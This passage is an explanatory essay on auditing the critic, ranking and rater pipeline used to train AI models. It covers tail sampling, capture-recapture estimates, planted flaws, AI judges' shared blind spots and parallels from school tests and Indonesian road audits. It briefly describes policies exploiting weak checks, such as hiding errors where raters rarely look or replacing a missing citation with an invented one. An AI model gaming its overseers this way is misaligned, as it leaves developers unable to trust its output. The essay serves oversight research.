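Suppose a batch of answers leaves 1,000 critiques in the tail. Auditors check a random 100 and find 4 that are both valid and severe. The best estimate is therefore 4% of the tail, or about 40 critiques. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 11 to 99, so the audit shows that the cutoff keeps raters from seeing some serious flaws but gives only a rough idea of how many.

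An audit that finds no severe critiques may also have missed some. If a share *p* of the tail is severe, a random sample of *n* critiques will include no severe ones with probability of about *(1 − p)ⁿ*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A sample of 100 with no severe critiques is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3%, or 30 severe critiques in the tail. To lower that limit to 0.5%, auditors would have to check about 600 critiques.

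Whether a rate of 4% is harmless depends on how many severe critiques raters saw. If they accepted 60 from the display and another 40 were in the tail, they saw only 60% of the severe critiques the critic wrote. Given the uncertainty about the tail, the true figure could be from 38% to 85%.

Lawyers use the same method when they have to search a huge collection for documents relevant to a lawsuit and software helps decide which ones people read. In an elusion test, they take a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to read or hand over and measure how many are relevant. According to ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work, elusion tests are supplementing or even replacing the older practice of measuring against a control set, partly because relevant documents can be so rare that a useful control set would have to be very large.

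However, ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate how much of the relevant material a search has found. It recommends also sampling documents that reviewers have already marked relevant or irrelevant. For critiques, this means checking some that raters accepted. If 15 of the 60 accepted critiques turn out to be false or trivial, raters saw 45 of 85 severe critiques, or 53%.

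Auditors make mistakes too, and these matter more when severe critiques are rare. If auditors recognize 90% of the 40 severe critiques but wrongly accept 2% of the other 960, they will estimate about 55 severe critiques on average. Getting a second opinion on every critique they accept would catch most of the wrong acceptances with little extra work, since few critiques need rechecking.

Developers can get a better estimate from the same 100 checks by sampling more heavily where they expect to find severe flaws. Suppose a model predicts that 100 of the 1,000 hidden critiques have severe flaws. Of those 100, 30 actually do, as do 10 of the other 900. The table shows the typical error (one standard deviation) in the estimated total for different ways of dividing the checks between the two groups.

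| Checks among the 100 predicted severe | Checks among the other 900 | Typical error in the estimate of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No division, 100 drawn from the whole tail | | 19 |
| 30 | 70 | 13 |
| 60 | 40 | 15 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 |

Moderate oversampling helps, but putting nearly all the checks where the model predicts trouble is worse than ignoring its predictions. With only 10 checks among the other 900, each severe critique found there has to count as 90. As with random display, this weighting works only if every hidden critique has a known chance of being sampled. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) used samples with known probabilities to compare document-search methods fairly without judging every document.

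### Searching whole answers

A full review can find flaws outside the critic's list, but the reviewer will miss some too. *Capture-recapture* can be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. Software engineers borrowed the method from biologists, who mark and release the animals they catch, then count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's introduction to software inspection to 1992.

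Suppose the critic correctly lists 30 flaws in a set of answers, counting both displayed and hidden critiques. A reviewer who hasn't seen the list finds 20 flaws, 12 of which are on it. The reviewer has found 12 of the critic's 30, or 40%. If the reviewer also found 40% of all the flaws, the answers contain 20 / 0.4 = 50 flaws.

| | Reviewer found it | Reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Critic listed it | 12 | 18 |
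| Critic didn't list it | 8 | about 12 |

The critic and the reviewer together found 38 flaws, so about 12 remain that neither found. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives a formula that produces the same number directly. It multiplies the number of flaws that only the first inspector found by the number that only the second found, then divides by the number that both found. Here that is 18 × 8 / 12 = 12.

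Suppose a critic finds 30 of 50 flaws and raters see only the top 10. A tail audit could find the 20 flaws the cutoff hid, but not the 20 the critic missed. Showing raters the entire list would raise the share of flaws they see from 20% to 60%, and any further improvement would require a better critic.

### When both miss the same flaws

The estimate assumes that the reviewer is no more likely to find a flaw the critic listed than one it missed. In practice, some flaws are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. Suppose a set of answers has 100 flaws, half of them easy and half hard, and the critic and the reviewer each find 60% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 35, and on average they share 18.5. The formula gives 35 × 35 / 18.5, or about 66 flaws, which would leave about 15 that neither found. The actual number is about 48.

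The estimate can also be too high if a critic and a reviewer have different strengths. If the critic finds 60% of coding errors and 10% of medical errors, and the reviewer does the reverse, they share only 6 of the 100 flaws and the estimate rises to about 204. Inconsistent matching also raises the estimate. In the earlier example, if the software fails to match 3 of the 12 shared flaws, the estimate rises from 50 to about 67.

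Tests with software documents suggest that estimates are more often too low. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used records of people inspecting documents with known defects and combined the inspectors into teams of two to six. No method was accurate with fewer than four inspectors. For teams of three, the best method, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others, gave estimates that were typically 27% too low. Some other methods were closer on average but occasionally gave estimates several times too high.

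Four independent reviews of one answer would take more than three hours if each took the fifty minutes that McAleese and colleagues' contractors typically needed. But a rough estimate can be good enough for a yes-or-no decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person inspections under 48 sets of conditions, varying the inspectors' ability and how many defects were hard to find. The best estimator, a version of the formula corrected for small samples, led to better decisions about whether to inspect again than the usual practice of never reinspecting. *Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found the same for defects that students had made naturally in real project documents, although the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

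This method will work better on a batch of AI answers than on a single answer with four or five flaws. It also depends on reviewers searching without the critic's list, because seeing the list would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

### Planting flaws on purpose

Developers can measure display probability directly by inserting a known flaw into answers. Suppose they change a correct unit to a wrong one in 200 dosing guides and run the critic and the ranking as usual. The critic describes the error in 120 guides, and the display includes that critique in 24. The display probability is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 17%. The critic missed the error in 80 guides, and the cutoff hid the critique in the other 96.

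The same guides can show whether the policy is penalized for the error. Developers have the reward model score each guide with and without the wrong unit, then compare the average difference in score with the harm the error does. If the error does 3 points of harm but lowers the predicted rating by 0.6, the policy receives a fifth of the full penalty. The display alone would account for only 0.36 points (12% of 3), so raters must sometimes find the error unaided, or the reward model must be generalizing from other answers.

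Developers could also plant flaws to test whether the display shows raters hidden flaws as answers improve. They could put the same wrong unit into guides with zero, three and six nitpicks, and measure how often the display includes the critique of the unit. This needs no training run, but it wouldn't show whether training ever produces the cleaner guides.

McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs by hand, but results are easier to compare when the flaws come from a fixed set of types. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted 145 errors in research manuscripts to test AI reviewers. In one type, the introduction reports a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results still report 2.25. Another type replaces a statement that training and testing used separate data with one that they used the same data. The correct versions remain elsewhere in the paper, so a careful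 reader can prove each planted statement wrong.

Planted flaws may still be easier or harder to find than those the policy produces, and training makes this worse. Suppose half of a policy's errors are in tables, where the display includes them 50% of the time, and half are in script comments, where it includes them 2% of the time. Flaws planted in the same proportions would be displayed 26% of the time. If training then removes the errors in tables, almost all the remaining errors are the kind that raters see 2% of the time. The original planted flaws would still give a figure of 26%, which makes the display look much better than it is.

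### Datasets with known flaws

Developers also need to know how good their reviewers are. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five groups of long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked with their errors. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Models had to judge whether each solution was flawed and, if so, identify the error. The table shows how often the best model and human experts identified the flaw that the annotators had marked.

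| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Mistaken arguments about Python programs | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict for wrong reasons | 40% | 26% |
| Statements about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Statements about surgery | 82% | 85% |

The first human figure comes from one clinician and the last from a majority vote of three, so the rows aren't a fair comparison of fields. Another model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and may have favored some wordings. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

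The third row suggests that full reviews can miss faulty reasoning, since models and people both tended to overlook it when the conclusion was correct. For example, a dosing guide can give the right dose for a typical adult through a calculation that fails for a child, and a reviewer who checks only the final number would pass it.

Recognizing that an answer is wrong is also a different skill from finding the error. On science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the mistake. An auditor like GPT-4o could help estimate how many answers are bad, but would be less useful for correcting the critic, which needs to learn what it missed.

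Recchia and colleagues point out that many of the flaws in their study are artificial and may differ from the flaws of a model trained against a critic. The longer version of the paper, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), suggests adding errors from systems trained to evade detection.

### Can a stronger model do the auditing?

A more capable AI judge could check every hidden critique and search every answer for flaws, at a lower cost than having people check a few. *Rubric Dropout* already used a stronger judge to grade its models every 20 steps. But the judge may miss the same flaws as the critic.

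*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a cheaper kind of judge, called a decision model, was confidently wrong. Three language models judged the same cases, and 218 of their 252 verdicts repeated the error, when about 121 were expected to. The paper suggests that a criterion's wording may point clearly to one answer, so every judge gives that answer even when the human label is different. Some of the shared errors could therefore be problems with the labels. But an auditor instructed from the same text as the critic would share those problems.

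In the capture-recapture example, the critic missed 20 of 50 flaws. An AI auditor that also missed 87% of those 20 would find about 3 of them. If it also found 27 of the 30 flaws the critic had listed, the formula would give a total of 33 flaws instead of 50, and the critic would seem to have found nearly all of them.

It's safer to use the AI judge to sort critiques and have people check both piles. Suppose the judge examines the 1,000 hidden critiques and flags 60 as severe. People check all 60 and confirm 30. They also check a random 100 of the 940 unflagged critiques and find one severe critique, which suggests about 9 in that pile. The estimated total is about 39, but the 95% interval for the unflagged pile runs from almost none to about 51. Finding severe critiques takes much less work with the judge, but people still have to check a large sample of the unflagged pile to learn how many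 it missed.

Developers also can't measure the judge's error rate once and reuse it. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rate can depend on the behavior it is judging, so a correction based on one agent may be wrong for another. In training, the policy changes with every update and may move toward the answers the judge gets wrong. The paper recommends correcting a judge's results only where the calibration data cover the agent being judged, and otherwise reporting a range. It doesn't test this procedure on real agents with live AI judges.

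### Which answers to review, and when

Developers can review random answers or those that look most suspicious, and the two choices do different jobs. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among the answers that nobody reviews:

*overall error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share of answers reviewed)*

Suppose 10% of answers have a serious flaw and people review 20% of all answers. If they choose which answers to review using a warning score, and this catches half of the flawed ones, 6.25% of the unreviewed answers are flawed. If they review a random sample instead, about 10% of the unreviewed answers are flawed, but developers can estimate that rate from the sample, which they can't do by reviewing only suspicious answers. A sensible plan would divide the reviews between the two methods.

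The formula also shows why a falling error rate among unreviewed answers doesn't prove that the checks have improved. If the policy gets better and only 2% of its answers are flawed, then 1.25% of unreviewed answers are flawed, even though the same warning score still catches only half of the flawed answers.

Because the policy keeps changing, it is usually better to spread full reviews across several checkpoints than to do them all at one. Suppose developers have time for 500 full reviews, about 420 hours of work at fifty minutes each, and reviewers recognize the flaw whenever they see it. If they review a batch of 50 answers at each of ten checkpoints, a flaw that suddenly spreads to 10% of answers has a 99.5% chance of appearing in the next batch. Reviewers also have a 95% chance of finding a rare flaw that stays at 0.6% throughout, the same as if they reviewed all 500 answers at one checkpoint.

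But the more often developers check, the more likely it is that at least one interval will miss the true rate. If they calculate a separate 95% interval at each of ten checkpoints, the chance is 40%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends a confidence sequence instead, a series of intervals wide enough that all of them contain the true rate with 95% probability, however often developers check.

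Audits can follow a fixed timetable, as long as the answers are chosen at random, because ordinary training doesn't respond to the threat of a check. Surprise matters more for raters, who may work more carefully on answers they know someone will check.

What developers should do about a serious flaw depends on where the penalty was lost:

- If the critique was in the tail, they can teach the ranking model that such critiques are severe, using the auditors' judgments as labels.
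- If the critic never wrote it, a new ranking won't help, and the critic itself needs more training.
- If raters saw the critique and rejected it, they may need better instructions or more time.
- If raters penalize the flaw but the reward model doesn't, the reward model needs ratings of more recent answers.

Correcting only the audited ratings barely changes the average penalty for an error. Suppose 500 of 10,000 rated answers contain a wrong unit that no rater penalized. Reviewers check 100 answers at random, find 5 with a wrong unit, and take 3 points off each. The average penalty across the 500 answers is now 0.03 points. To restore most of the penalty, developers would have to use those 5 cases to search for the other 495 and have raters look at them again.

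If severe flaws are spreading from one checkpoint to the next, it makes sense to pause training until the new ratings are ready. Otherwise the policy keeps learning from a reward that developers know is wrong.

### Keeping some audits out of training

An audit becomes a worse measure of a system once developers use it to improve that system. A ranking model trained on last month's audited critiques will do well on those critiques but may do no better than before on others. Developers should therefore set aside some answers, planted flaws and auditors' judgments, and never train the policy, the critic or the ranking and reward models on them.

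Even if developers use an audit only to choose between checkpoints, it tends to underestimate the chosen checkpoint's error rate. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a serious flaw in 10% of their answers, and reviewers examine 50 answers from each. By luck, the best-looking checkpoint will have only about 2 flawed answers in its sample. If developers pick that checkpoint and report an error rate of 4%, the reported rate will be less than half the true one. A fresh sample from the chosen checkpoint would bring the estimate back to about 10%.

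Auditors' expectations can also bias the results. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to compare software-assisted document review with fully manual review using a validation sample that doesn't predetermine the result. A simple precaution when auditing critiques is to mix hidden and displayed ones and remove the ranking scores, so that auditors can't tell which ones the system ranked low.

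### Audit questions in school tests

Schools have faced a similar problem for decades. When a test has serious consequences for teachers, they concentrate on what it usually covers, and scores can rise much faster than students' knowledge. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) quotes a teacher on the effect of scoring guides: "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

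Koretz and Béguin define a skill's effective weight in a test as the change in the score when a student gets slightly better at that skill. They compare this weight with how much the skill matters for the conclusions people draw from the score. A flaw's effective weight in a rating can be defined similarly, as the change in the rating when the policy fixes that flaw. When raters see only the critiques above a cutoff, this weight can be zero even for a very important flaw.

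They propose hiding audit questions inside the ordinary test. These questions cover neglected material, or familiar material in an unfamiliar form. One test-preparation book told students they could answer most questions about the Pythagorean theorem by remembering the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A student who has only memorized the ratios will fail a question whose answer isn't a whole number. If students do well on the usual questions and badly on the audit questions, their scores are probably inflated.

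The five designs in the paper differ mainly in when the audit questions first appear. If designers include them from the first year, they get a baseline before scores are inflated, but they have to guess which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers may discover the audit questions too. If designers add them later, they can target known tricks, but scores may already be inflated, and the audit may underestimate the inflation. One design rotates several sets of audit questions, and another combines an initial set with later additions. Developers who plant flaws face the same choice. They could measure a fixed set of planted flaws before training starts and add new types when reviews find new habits.

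The 2010 paper has no trial data. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports later studies of the idea in New York State's mathematics tests, where scores were already known to be inflated. Over three years, eighth-grade scores had risen nearly seven times as much as the state's scores on a national test with lower stakes. In one study, the researchers added six audit questions to short trial tests. In another, they could add no more than four to each version of the real test. A third study used questions on topics that the state hadn't tested before.

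In many of the trials, the score gap between ordinary and audit questions was larger where earlier research had found more test preparation, such as among students just below the passing mark and in poorer schools. Other trials found nothing, which isn't surprising with so few audit questions. So a few audit questions can sometimes detect inflation, but the studies don't show that they make teachers teach more broadly. The studies are even weaker evidence on whether planted flaws would change what a policy learns, because the results would first have to affect its reward.

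### What happened when every village expected an audit

An experiment in Indonesia tested whether audits change behavior. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages that were about to build roads with government money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that their project was certain to be audited and that the auditors would read out the results at a public meeting.

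To measure how much money went missing, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads, estimate the materials used, and check local prices and wages. They compared the likely cost with what the village said it had spent. Villagers didn't know in advance that the engineers would come, and the auditors never saw the engineers' data. This measure of corruption was therefore separate from the audits, like a set of reviews that developers keep out of training.

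Missing spending on roads averaged 27.7% in villages with the normal audit rate and 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The estimated effect was smaller and not statistically significant in one version of the analysis, but it stayed near nine percentage points in every version that included related work such as drains and retaining walls. Villages already audited once during construction did no better than those still waiting for their audit, so the threat of an audit seems to have caused the improvement.

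Almost a fifth of the money was missing even when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly paperwork faults, such as missing receipts or an incorrect ledger, which rarely proved theft. Reviewers of AI answers could similarly examine everything and still record mostly the flaws that are easiest to document.

The auditors also didn't check who got the jobs. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials 8 points more likely. Olken considers this suggestive evidence that officials switched from one kind of corruption to another, though they may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. If officials did switch, they acted like a policy that replaces a missing citation with an invented one.

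But village officials responded to the announcement of an audit, and an announcement would have no effect on a model in ordinary training. The experiment also compared a 4% chance of an audit with a guaranteed one, so it doesn't show whether reviewing one answer in ten would be enough.
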